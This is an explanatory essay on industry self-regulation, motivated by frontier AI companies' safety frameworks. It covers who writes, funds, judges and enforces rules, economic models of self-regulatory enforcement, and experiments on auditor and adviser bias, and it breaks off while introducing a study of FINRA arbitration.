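# Industry self-regulation of AI safety: who writes the standards and who judges compliance

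## What industry self-regulation is and which tasks it divides

Industry self-regulation means that firms set and enforce rules on their own conduct, either alone or through a body they fund. Advertisers, toy makers, direct sellers, video-game publishers and telephone companies all run such schemes. Most schemes have a code of written rules and some procedure for dealing with firms that break it. A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces the rules for an industry's firms, usually with the industry's money.

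Self-regulation appeals to both firms and governments. Firms know their products better than officials do, and they can amend a code faster than a legislature can amend a law. Governments save on inspection and enforcement, and sometimes they have little choice. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a study of consumer schemes published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, notes that rights of free expression can stop a government from regulating how businesses advertise. The OECD also warns that firms may agree only on weak rules or ignore the rules they agreed on, and that the self-regulatory body may be captured, which means that a rule-maker or judge comes to favour the interests of the firms it oversees.

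A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each governs itself largely through a safety framework, its own published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, calls these frameworks purely voluntary and argues for a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) under government supervision. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). California's governor, by contrast, wants the state to set baseline standards for every AI company, under recommendations he unveiled in November 2026 and summarised in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

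People use "self-regulation" for quite different things, so the word alone is a poor basis for argument. In *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008), Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, used it only for schemes without formal government oversight. The OECD's definition includes schemes that firms run together with government, and even schemes that firms are legally required to join. *Various forms of official recognition for advertising self-regulation* (2019), from the advertising bodies' international network ICAS, describes a system managed by industry representatives, funded by the industry and independent of public authorities. A stockbrokers' body that needs a government agency's approval for its rules therefore counts as self-regulation under the OECD's definition but not under Ofcom's. It is better to ask who does each of five jobs: writing the rules, paying for the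 body, judging cases, punishing breaches and supervising the whole system.

### One complaint, five tasks

In a hypothetical case, a woman cancels her gym membership by email, but the gym keeps charging her for four months. The gym belongs to a trade body with a code and a complaints panel, so she complains to the panel.

The customer's chances depend first on the drafter, who writes and amends the code. Suppose a committee of gym chains wrote that customers may cancel at any time "in writing, at the branch". Her emailed cancellation would not count, and she would lose before anyone looked at her case. If consumer groups had been on the committee, they might have had "at the branch" removed. Australian law requires telecoms firms to consult consumer representatives, among others, before the regulator will register a code. Consumer organisations helped draft the 2012 code there, which the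 OECD credits with significantly better protection on billing and complaints.

Suppose the gym code does cover email. The gyms fund the panel through a levy on each branch, and the chain she is complaining about pays a quarter of the total. The panel's staff know, without the chain telling them, that they would lose a quarter of their funding if it left.

An adjudicator then decides whether the firm has broken the code. This could be the trade body's own staff, a committee of managers from rival gyms, or a panel with lay members (people with no current tie to the industry). Even with the same rule, these groups might disagree about whether four months of charges is a breach or an administrative delay.

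If the panel orders the gym to refund her and the gym refuses, the body can publish the ruling or expel the gym. A gym that doesn't much value its membership badge can accept either penalty. The Direct Marketing Association in the United States had this problem with the list it kept from 1985 of people who did not want sales calls, because it could penalise only its own members. The government found the scheme ineffective and later wrote a binding rule with civil penalties. Other industries leave it to the state to punish companies that refuse to comply. The National Advertising Division, an American industry body, rules on advertisements itself but refers advertisers who ignore its recommendations to the Federal Trade Commission, a government agency.

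Finally, someone may supervise the whole scheme. If a consumer ministry has to approve the gym code, its officials can strike out "at the branch" before the woman signs up. If the ministry has only a backstop, a power to act when self-regulation fails or a firm ignores a ruling, it steps in after she and many others have lost their money. Formal supervision is patchy in practice. Across the 23 schemes the OECD examined, governments had a formal role in developing fewer than half and in evaluating slightly fewer than half, and they did much less of the authorising and enforcing. Consumer groups had a minor role throughout. Governments, businesses and others with a stake in the schemes supplied these cases, mostly without independent evaluation, and the cases leave out areas where self-regulation did not work. This makes them a poor guide to how well such schemes perform, though they still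 give a fair picture of how people build them.

An industry can keep some of these tasks and give up others, and the tasks it keeps may matter more than those it gives up. Even an impartial panel cannot award the woman a refund that the code does not promise, and a generous code will not help her much if the panel fears losing a quarter of its budget. A claim that a body is independent should therefore specify in which task and from whom.

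### The main forms, in order of outside control

Ofcom treats regulation as a continuum from private contracts to full statutory control. Five points on it cover most of the arrangements that matter for AI.

A single firm's own policy is at one end of the range. The firm writes the policy, decides whether it has complied, and can amend the policy whenever it becomes inconvenient. A safety framework starts this way, though the developer or a legislature may then add outside checks.

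A trade association code binds several firms to the same rules, so no member can rewrite them alone, and each has some reason to report a rival that cheats. But the association works for its members, and expulsion is often the harshest penalty it can impose.

The third form is a separate, industry-funded body that puts complaints before a panel that includes lay judges from outside the industry. One example is the British Advertising Standards Authority, which, according to a UK government case study, dates to 1962 as the independent body to administer the advertising industry's code.

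In a supervised SRO, a government agency can approve, change or overturn the private body's rules and rulings. The standard example is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas, who advocates the model, describes how FINRA and the SEC divide the work. Every brokerage firm must belong to FINRA, and industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's. FINRA writes the rules and the SEC approves them, though minor changes take effect on publication and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also investigates firms, judges whether they complied, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

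Direct regulation is at the opposite end of the range from self-regulation. A legislature or agency makes the rules, and public authorities enforce them. The industry may still pay for this through licence fees, and officials often depend on firms for information.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who judges | Who punishes | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's own policy | The firm | The firm | The firm | The firm | Nobody outside, unless the law adds a check |
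| Trade association code | Member firms | Member firms, through dues | Association staff or a committee of members | The association, up to expulsion | Usually nobody outside |
| Industry-funded body with lay judges | Usually an industry committee | The industry, through a levy or fees | A panel with lay members | The body, mostly through publicity; sometimes a public authority for firms that refuse | The body's own board; sometimes a public backstop |
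| Supervised SRO | The SRO, with agency approval | The industry, through compulsory fees | The SRO, with appeal to the agency and courts | The SRO, with fines and bans | A government agency |
| Direct regulation | A legislature or agency | Taxpayers, or firms through licence fees | An agency or court | An agency or court | The legislature and the courts |

Real bodies do not always fit in one row. Ofcom uses "co-regulation" for schemes in which industry and public authorities share the work and the authorities typically keep backstop powers; a supervised SRO is one kind. Respondents to Ofcom's 2008 consultation cited the Advertising Standards Authority's work on non-broadcast advertisements as an example of self-regulation, while its work on broadcast advertisements was co-regulation with Ofcom.

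### Devices for independence

Where firms pay for the body that judges them, its designers usually add some protection for the judges. The most common is to include lay members, often as a majority. Ofcom thought independent members desirable in most schemes, and the SEC requires that most of FINRA's directors come from outside the industry. But the mix of members is not enough to show whether a body is independent. The Cosmetic Ingredient Review, which assesses the safety of ingredients in American cosmetics, had a seven-member steering committee when the OECD described it. The committee included a dermatologist, a toxicologist, a consumer representative, an industry scientist and two executives of the trade association that pays for the review, one of whom was the chair. The OECD still describes the review process as independent of the association, and it may well be, but to judge that,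 one would want to know who picks the outsiders, how long they serve and who can remove them.

Funding at arm's length is meant to stop a large contributor, such as the gym chain that pays a quarter of the budget, from influencing the panel. A separate office collects the levy, so panel members need not know who has paid and who is late. But the industry as a whole can still underfund the body if payment is voluntary. Ofcom advised basing the budget on what the scheme needs to do its job, regardless of what the industry is willing to contribute. Compulsory fees, as at FINRA, come closer to that, but they require a law.

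Many schemes also separate drafting from judging. Staff who have spent a year negotiating a clause with firms know what the firms thought they were agreeing to, and may interpret the clause that way when a complaint comes in. Different staff can interpret it without that history, though they still have to work from the drafters' wording.

An appeal gives the losing party a second hearing. Ofcom's *Criteria for promoting effective co and self-regulation* includes an appropriate appeals mechanism among its tests for handing work to an industry body. How much an appeal helps depends largely on who hears it and who may bring it. A second panel funded by the same source as the first may catch careless mistakes but is less likely to correct a bias they share. If only firms may appeal, only rulings for the complainant can be challenged, which gives the adjudicator a reason to rule for the firm.

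Publishing reasons takes little effort and makes a panel's rulings easier to check. If the panel has to explain why the gym's four months were a mere delay, a journalist can compare that ruling with last year's. Ofcom asked for less as a minimum, an annual report with some objective review, and wanted schemes to disclose what penalties they could impose and whether they had imposed them.

None of this changes what a firm gains by breaking the code. Before considering institutional design, Ofcom would ask whether the industry has a collective interest in solving the problem, whether its likely solution would suit the public, whether individual firms would do better by staying out or by joining and cheating, and whether the industry can set clear objectives. If the answers were bad, it would look to co-regulation or statute. The Australian Law Reform Commission says self-regulation may be feasible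 where the problem is a low-risk event and raises no major public health and safety concern. The catastrophic harms that frontier developers themselves warn about would not meet those conditions, although developers might still be able to use a supervised SRO.

### How to read the evidence

Nearly all research on these schemes faces two difficulties, the first of which is the threat of law. Industries seldom adopt codes without a specific reason. An Australian government taskforce, in the Australian Treasury's *Chapter 7*, expected such reasons to include winning customers' confidence or wanting to "head off" regulation. The OECD found that schemes had frequently begun in response to a threat of government rules.

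The threat of government regulation makes it hard to measure the effect of an industry code, as American mobile phone bills show. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission proposed a rule against "bill shock", the surprise of a huge monthly charge. The carriers' association revised its code, which by October 2011 provided for free alerts about usage and international roaming. The Commission put its rule on hold but kept the right to act if carriers did not comply. If surprise bills then became rarer, the cause might be the alerts, or it might be the carriers' knowledge that the Commission was watching, which would have influenced them with or without a code. Comparing bills before and after the code would not separate these effects. Better evidence comes from firms that faced the same threat without joining the code, or from later years in which the code remained but the threat had gone.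 This matters to anyone copying a scheme, because a code that worked while legislation was pending may do very little where none is proposed.

The second difficulty is the compliance rate that self-regulatory bodies like to publish. In the gym example, suppose there are 1,000 gyms and 600 have joined the trade body. Its staff check the 600 against the code, find that 30 refuse cancellations made in writing at the branch, and report 95% compliance. A consumer group then tests the same 600 gyms against a broader rule, that a gym must honour any clear cancellation. It finds that another 150 ignore emails, and the rate drops to 70%. When the group adds the 400 gyms outside the scheme, 220 of which fail, the rate drops to 60%. All three figures are correct, but they differ because the code forbids less than customers care about and does not cover every gym.

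It also matters who counts the cases, because a body's own staff can decide which to open, which to settle informally and which to leave out of the total. Outsiders may find problems that this total misses. In 2013 the UK business department surveyed payday-loan customers about whether lenders were following the standards the industry had adopted the year before. The answers showed that lenders did not fully comply, and the OECD reports that the department found the industry had failed to regulate itself effectively.

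## What economic models predict about industry-run enforcement

Because the records of real schemes are hard to interpret, economists have also studied self-regulation with theoretical models. They specify what each party wants and can observe, then work out how it would behave. The best-known model of industry-run enforcement is about dishonest investment agents, but much of the reasoning applies to other industries.

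### Why a members' body investigates too little

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, consider an agent who invests money for a customer. Only the agent sees whether the investment does well or badly. If it does well, the agent can report a bad result and keep the difference. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) can investigate reports of bad results and fine any agent who lied, but each investigation costs money.

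The SRO first chooses how often to investigate and how much to fine. Agents then compete for customers by offering contracts that specify what the customer receives after each result. Customers take the best contract or put their money elsewhere. After the agent reports the result, the SRO investigates at the rate it chose. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the SRO wants to make its members, the agents, as well off as possible.

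The threat of a fine can keep an agent honest, and so can a success fee that the agent earns only by reporting a good result. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) calls these the whip and the carrot. When investigations are frequent, a small fee is enough, because lying is risky. When they are rare, the fee has to come close to what the agent could steal. Customers therefore have to pay higher fees to keep agents honest when an SRO is lax, and its members collect the extra money. No agent can win business by accepting a smaller fee, since customers would expect that agent to cheat.

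Van Koten and Ortmann put numbers on the model so that they could test it in a laboratory. An investment returns 200 with a probability of 25% and otherwise 20, so a lying agent can keep 180. What customers could earn elsewhere ranges evenly from 5 to 105. An SRO investigation costs 10, which customers pay for in advance. Without any government involvement, their formulas give these results:

| Share of bad reports the SRO investigates | Success fee that keeps an agent honest | Customers who take part | Members' payoff | Customers' payoff |
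|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | about 83 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| 67% | about 20 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

An SRO that serves its members chooses 32%. It would not choose zero, because too many customers would leave, but customers would do nearly twice as well at 67%.

At each of these rates, the fee is just large enough to prevent cheating, so nobody cheats. Customers lose because they pay that fee. An SRO could therefore publish a perfect compliance record and still be much too lax, which is one more reason to be wary of SROs' reported compliance rates.

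In an earlier version of the model, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (2000), control of enforcement is worth as much as a monopoly to agents who don't mind risk, even though they compete with each other. Cheaper investigations may lead the SRO to carry out fewer of them. Enforcement gets stricter when customers have better alternatives, because the SRO then has more business to lose.

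These predictions depend on whose income the SRO is trying to raise. In *Demutualization and Enforcement Incentives at Self-regulatory Financial Exchanges*, Reiffen and Robe (2008) compared member-owned exchanges with exchanges owned by outside shareholders. They found that in many circumstances a shareholder-owned exchange has more reason to enforce the rules on how agents treat customers, because its owners don't receive the agents' success fees and so gain little from keeping those fees high. American regulators and the International Monetary Fund had worried that exchanges run for profit would enforce too little. The result does not cover other rules that exchanges enforce, such as standards for listing companies.

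An SRO can even leave customers worse off than having none. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) models a market in which customers can also punish agents through the agents' reputations. Reputation is a crude penalty because an honest agent may have bad luck, whereas an investigation penalises only proven fraud. But the threat of SRO investigations can displace the reputational penalty, which benefits agents and harms customers.

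### How a government that can step in changes the result

DeMarzo and colleagues then add a government that can also investigate agents. The government aims to make customers as well off as possible, but its investigations cost more than the SRO's. It sees how often the SRO investigates before deciding what to do, and if the SRO investigates less than the government would have alone, the government makes up the difference.

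In Van Koten and Ortmann's numerical example, a government investigation costs 40. If the SRO investigates 32% of bad reports, the government investigates another 32%. The success fee then falls, customers have to pay for the public investigations, and the members' payoff drops from 17 to 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government investigates none and the members get 11, so the SRO chooses 67%. DeMarzo and colleagues likewise describe the general result as the SRO enforcing just enough to pre-empt the government.

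Van Koten and Ortmann had 168 people in Prague play the SRO or the government for ten rounds, with real money at stake. Early on, fewer than half the pairs typically made the choices that theory predicts. By the last rounds 50% to 60% did, compared with the 11% expected by chance. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because participants read their payoffs from a table. The experiment therefore tested whether people can work out the game, not whether real SROs face such payoffs. Also, in one variant the options were so coarse that the predicted outcome was a lax SRO with the government making up the shortfall, and the researchers counted those choices as successes too.

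The more serious problem is the assumption that the government can see how strict the SRO is. An SRO can announce one rate of investigation and carry out another. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and meta-regulation*, models a government that can check only afterwards. If the government trusts a promised investigation rate of 67% and does not investigate, the SRO can quietly drop to 32% and raise its members' payoff from 11 to 17. The government expects this and investigates for itself, which leaves the SRO no reason to investigate at all. Members then get a payoff of 8 and customers get 6, compared with 11 and 13 under a trustworthy SRO.

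In a test with 144 participants, 75% to 85% of pairs reached this bad outcome in the last few rounds. Van Koten also shows that the SRO stops investigating if the government commits to its own rate first. He proposes that a public authority verify that the SRO carries out its announced policy. The authority need not investigate the members itself. This assumes the SRO is honest about what it finds, but Van Koten cites work by the economist Núñez in which SROs have reason to cover up the violations they detect.

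### A worked example with harm to outsiders

In the model, investors who dislike the terms can take their money elsewhere, which limits how lax the SRO can be. People who live near a chemical plant have no such option. When harm falls on outsiders like them, an SRO's strictness depends more on how much of the loss comes back to the firms.

In a hypothetical industry, every firm is supposed to run a safety test. Skipping the test saves a firm 4 million, an inspection costs 10 million, and a firm caught skipping pays a fine of 20 million. If the industry body inspects one firm in five, a firm that skips the test can expect to pay 20 ÷ 5 = 4 million, exactly what it saved. That inspection rate is just enough to deter skipping, and it costs members 10 ÷ 5 = 2 million each.

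A skipped test has a 5% chance of causing harm of 400, an expected loss of 20. Counting everyone's losses, lax enforcement costs 20 − 4 = 16 and strict enforcement costs 2, so the public should want strict enforcement. If firms bear only a share *s* of the harm, through damages and lost sales, lax enforcement is worth 4 − 20*s* to them and strict enforcement is worth −2. They therefore prefer strict enforcement only if *s* exceeds 30%.

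The share of the harm that firms bear could easily be lower. A company worth 40 cannot pay for harm of 400, so bankruptcy alone would cap its share at 10%. Firms that put the chance of harm at 1% would expect a loss of only 4, and they would prefer lax enforcement even if they had to bear the whole loss.

If *s* is 10%, lax enforcement is worth 2 to each firm. If there is also a probability *t* that laxity brings a public takeover, in which an agency enforces the tests and its inspections cost each firm 5, lax enforcement is worth 2(1 − *t*) − 5*t*, or 2 − 7*t*. Strict enforcement is worth −2. Firms do better under strict enforcement if 2 − 7*t* is below −2, which requires *t* to exceed 4/7, or about 57%, so a vague possibility of legislation would not be enough.

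Liability and the threat of takeover can partly substitute for each other. A takeover probability above 40% would be enough to make firms strict if they bore 20% of the harm, but it would have to exceed two-thirds if they bore none. The threat also works only because public inspection costs firms more than their own strict scheme. If both cost 2, even a certain takeover would give firms no reason to be strict beforehand.

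### Codes adopted to forestall a law

In DeMarzo's model the government is always ready to act, but in practice somebody usually has to campaign for action, which takes money and time. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents a model based on this burden. Firms can restrain themselves voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to campaign for a law. The firms do just enough that consumers don't find a campaign worthwhile.

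Suppose a law would be worth 100 to consumers and campaigning for it would cost them 30. If firms adopt a code worth 75, the law would add only 25, so consumers don't campaign. They end up with 75, slightly more than the 70 they would have had from campaigning and winning. But if consumers were scattered and a campaign cost 80, a code worth 25 would be enough to prevent one. Codes of this kind are therefore weakest where the public finds it hardest to organise.

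Maxwell and colleagues also looked at releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases more where membership had grown. This fits the model, although growing membership might also reflect customers and employees who wanted cleaner plants regardless of what the legislature did.

The model assumes that firms can agree on a code, that consumers can judge its value, and that the code will last. If a campaign takes years to rebuild, firms can weaken the code once the campaign ends.

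A voluntary scheme can also be a sign that there is no threat of regulation. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) studies agreements in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made environmental taxes impossible. The two kinds of scheme could look much the same to an outside observer.

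### Free riding and adverse selection

The models so far treat the industry as a single actor. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Nuclear power is the usual example, since one company's accident hurts all the others. Because losses are shared, firms have a reason to want a strict code, but each also has a reason to leave the effort to the rest.

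Both reasons appear in the testing example if there are ten firms and the public blames all of them for any accident. Suppose the firms split 40% of the harm equally. If all ten skip their tests, each saves 4 and expects to lose 8, a net loss of 4. Strict enforcement costs each firm only 2, so all ten would vote for it. But if one firm leaves the scheme while the other nine stay, it saves 4, pays nothing for inspections and bears only a tenth of the industry's share of the harm it causes, or 0.8. It would gain 3.2 by leaving and lose 2 by staying, and each of the other nine has the same incentive to leave.

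*The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* describes how free riding and opportunism may drive firms out of a scheme until it collapses. Compulsory membership, which American brokers have with FINRA, keeps firms from leaving. A voluntary body has to offer a benefit that only members get, such as a badge that customers value.

But a badge can attract careless firms, a problem called adverse selection. Suppose customers can see who belongs to a scheme but can't see how members behave. A careless firm with a poor reputation has the most to gain from the badge, and if nobody checks its conduct, joining costs it little more than the dues. A careful firm gains less because customers already trust it. As careless firms join, the badge loses its value and careful firms have less reason to pay for it. Firms that were careful when they joined may also become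 less careful once the badge protects them, which economists call moral hazard.

These results assume that outsiders can't tell firms apart and that the scheme doesn't check its members. Regular inspections and a real risk of expulsion make membership costly for careless firms, so the scheme can attract careful firms instead. A voluntary scheme must be strict enough to keep careless firms out, but not so costly that careful ones leave.

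### Capture and raising rivals' costs

The models above assume that the government acts in customers' interests. The economist George Stigler challenged that assumption in 1971. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, credit him with undermining the idea that regulation arises only to correct market failures for the public's benefit. Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. In his account, governments supply regulation in exchange for firms' political support. A firm may have millions at stake in a rule that costs each customer a few dollars, so the firm hires lobbyists and the customers don't notice. His article is now the classic statement of capture theory, though Carrigan and Coglianese note that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

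Stigler allowed for exceptions, writing that an industry may seek regulation or have it "thrust upon it" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Quote of the Day*, 2018). Even so, a fiftieth-anniversary retrospective in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses and cites the article's most famous line as evidence.

Regulation can protect firms from competitors. A rule that costs every firm money can still benefit the largest if it burdens smaller rivals more. A testing programme that costs $50 million a year whatever the company's size would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $5 billion in sales and half the revenue of one with $100 million. The small company may close, and the large one could then earn more than $50 million from the small company's former customers. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Innes and Sam (2008) list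 it among the reasons firms cut pollution voluntarily, since the cuts may prompt tighter legal standards that hurt competitors. The other reasons they list include avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, who defends a milder version of Stigler's thesis. American drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do more good than harm. A standard that favours incumbents may therefore still be necessary, but the advantage it gives them is a reason to ask whether a cheaper test would protect the public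 equally well, and whether the incumbents who wrote the standard also meet it.

Firms can use strict rules to raise rivals' costs, whereas the agents in DeMarzo's model profit from lax enforcement. An industry body could combine the two by writing a demanding code that keeps newcomers out and inspecting existing members leniently, so the text of a code is poor evidence of how strictly the body enforces it.

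Defenders of self-regulation reply that Stigler was writing about public regulators. If firms can capture an agency, giving enforcement to the state may only change whom they lobby. Kidd (2022), in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, argues that markets, governments and industry bodies are all imperfect. Industry bodies have a less severe version of the knowledge problem, the Austrian economists' term for the difficulty of gathering information scattered among many people, but Kidd finds that they have incentive problems of their own. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that the form of control matters less than its features, such as whether anyone can contest a decision.

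The reply rightly rules out comparing a real industry body with an ideal agency, but it does not show that the industry body would do better. It also weakens the case for self-regulation in one respect, because the threat of a takeover by a captured agency is a weak one. In the testing example, suppose only half of all takeovers would lead to real enforcement and the other half would leave firms as they were. To make the industry strict, the probability of a takeover would then have to exceed 8/7, which is impossible, so no threat would be enough. An agency also has a legal duty to the public, so firms have to work to win it over, whereas the SRO in DeMarzo's model serves its members from the start.

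### What the models leave to measurement

Economic models are useful for identifying the conditions that determine the outcome of industry-run enforcement. These include how much of the harm firms bear, how likely and how unwelcome a government takeover of enforcement is, whether the government can see what the self-regulatory organization (SRO) really does, and whether firms can leave. Changing one condition can reverse the result, as van Koten showed by assuming that the government cannot see the SRO's true rate of investigation.

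Algebra cannot show whether a given industry meets the conditions. The 30% threshold depends on invented costs. If an inspection cost 20 instead of 10, firms would have to bear more than 40% of the harm before they preferred strictness. For a real industry, such as brokers or frontier AI developers, someone would have to use court awards, insurance and lost sales after past accidents to estimate the firms' share of the harm. An industry that has not yet had a major accident provides little evidence for that estimate. The chance of a takeover is even harder to estimate, because it can change with an election and firms act on their own guess about it. The easiest condition to check may be whether a government can see how strict an industry body is, because one can find out whether officials may open the body's case files and how often they do.

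## Experiments on who appoints and pays the judge

Researchers have had more success with the narrower question of whether judges decide differently depending on who appoints and pays them. The best evidence comes from studies of people outside self-regulatory bodies: pollution auditors in India, hired advisers in American experiments, and arbitrators who settle disputes between investors and stockbrokers. Like the adjudicator of an industry code, each has to give an honest answer when somebody with money at stake would prefer a different one.

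### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to file a yearly audit with the state's pollution regulator. The factory picks and pays the audit firm. The auditor visits three times a year, samples the air emissions and waste water, and reports to the factory and the regulator. As safeguards, the High Court that set up the system barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that file inaccurate reports.

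*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about $480 for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, would have cost roughly $800, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results.

To test an alternative, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the factories, picked at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom it had to accept. The auditor received a flat $900 from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically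 about ten days later. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how well the two sets of readings matched. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter $700.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of factories that had stayed in the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

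The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

Factories also polluted less once their auditors were more truthful. About six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new system than under the old one. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few very dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell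 to 0.11, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. Factories at more than ten times the limit faced a closure notice or disconnection from the power supply in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% above the limit, the figure was under 10%, so they had little to fear from an honest audit. An accurate judge is of limited use if nobody punishes the breaches it finds.

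### Which part of the Gujarat reform worked

The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because every factory in that system got all the parts together. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but factories still chose them, a factory could keep looking for a lenient auditor.

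Some evidence points to the effects of individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at factories in the new system but not at the others. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, provided nothing else changed for those factories at the same time. The repeat visits may have mattered too. Auditors whose work had recently been checked at a factory in the old system became more accurate at such factories, even though the factories still chose and paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative.

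There is no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment and central payment. Measuring them would require one group of factories that choose an auditor paid by a central pool, and another that pay an auditor chosen by someone else. The Gujarat results support changing both together and checking the auditor's work, but they don't show that a central pool alone would be enough.

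The experiment also lasted only two years. The researchers note that over a longer period, the college staff who repeated the readings might have begun to collude with auditors.

### Advisers who were paid to be accurate

Unlike auditors who knowingly invent readings, a judge may lean towards one side without noticing, and a laboratory is a better place to look for that kind of bias. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which 112 people took part in negotiations over the sale of a company. They worked in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about the company.

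The agents first advised their own side. Each then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see, and was told to be as impartial as possible. An agent earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of the $14 million valuation set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Despite this incentive, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

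The experimenters also varied how the agents earned their main fee. Some received a fixed $9, some earned more if their side got a better price, and some depended on their client for further business. The type of fee had no significant effect on the private valuations, but the study had only 56 agents, split across three fee types and two sides, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The firmer result is that agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from favouring their client.

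A second negotiation experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent the fixed fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns and hobbies. Private valuations again differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance.

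The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the first negotiation experiment, the two sides' valuations were nearly $8 million apart, while the agents' estimates of their bias would explain only about $1 million of that. In the second, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were right.

Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four firms. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference was small, and the auditors' own valuations did not differ significantly between the groups, but nobody had a real client to please. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently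 moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The negotiation results have another possible explanation. The agents had already given their clients partisan advice, and they may have kept their private figures close to it to seem consistent. If so, the finding applies best to people who act for a firm and then judge it, such as a consultant who helps a company prepare for a review and later sits on the review panel. It applies less to a panel member who has only ever judged. The laboratory participants also faced no punishment for a dishonest valuation, whereas a real auditor might.

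Paying for accuracy seems to have worked better in Gujarat than in the laboratory, probably because the tasks were different. An auditor who wanted the bonus could take the sample and write down the result. The laboratory agents had nothing to measure and had to weigh arguments about a company's prospects, many of which they had just used for one side. An industry panel that decides whether an advertisement is misleading, or whether a safety precaution was "reasonable", has a task more like the agents', so a bonus for accuracy may do little to improve its decisions, even if someone could define accuracy.

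### Arbitrators who need firms to choose them

American brokerage contracts almost always require customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of suing. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, runs the hearings. For each place on a panel, FINRA's computer draws a list of arbitrators at random. The customer and the firm each strike names they don't want and rank the rest, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the case. FINRA pays arbitrators set rates per hearing, but only if they are selected.

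Both sides have the same rights in this procedure, and neither can buy a ruling by offering a higher fee. But a brokerage firm may have been through many arbitrations, while its customer is usually new to it. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examined 4,699 disputes from 1998 to 2019 to see whether the firms' experience helped them.

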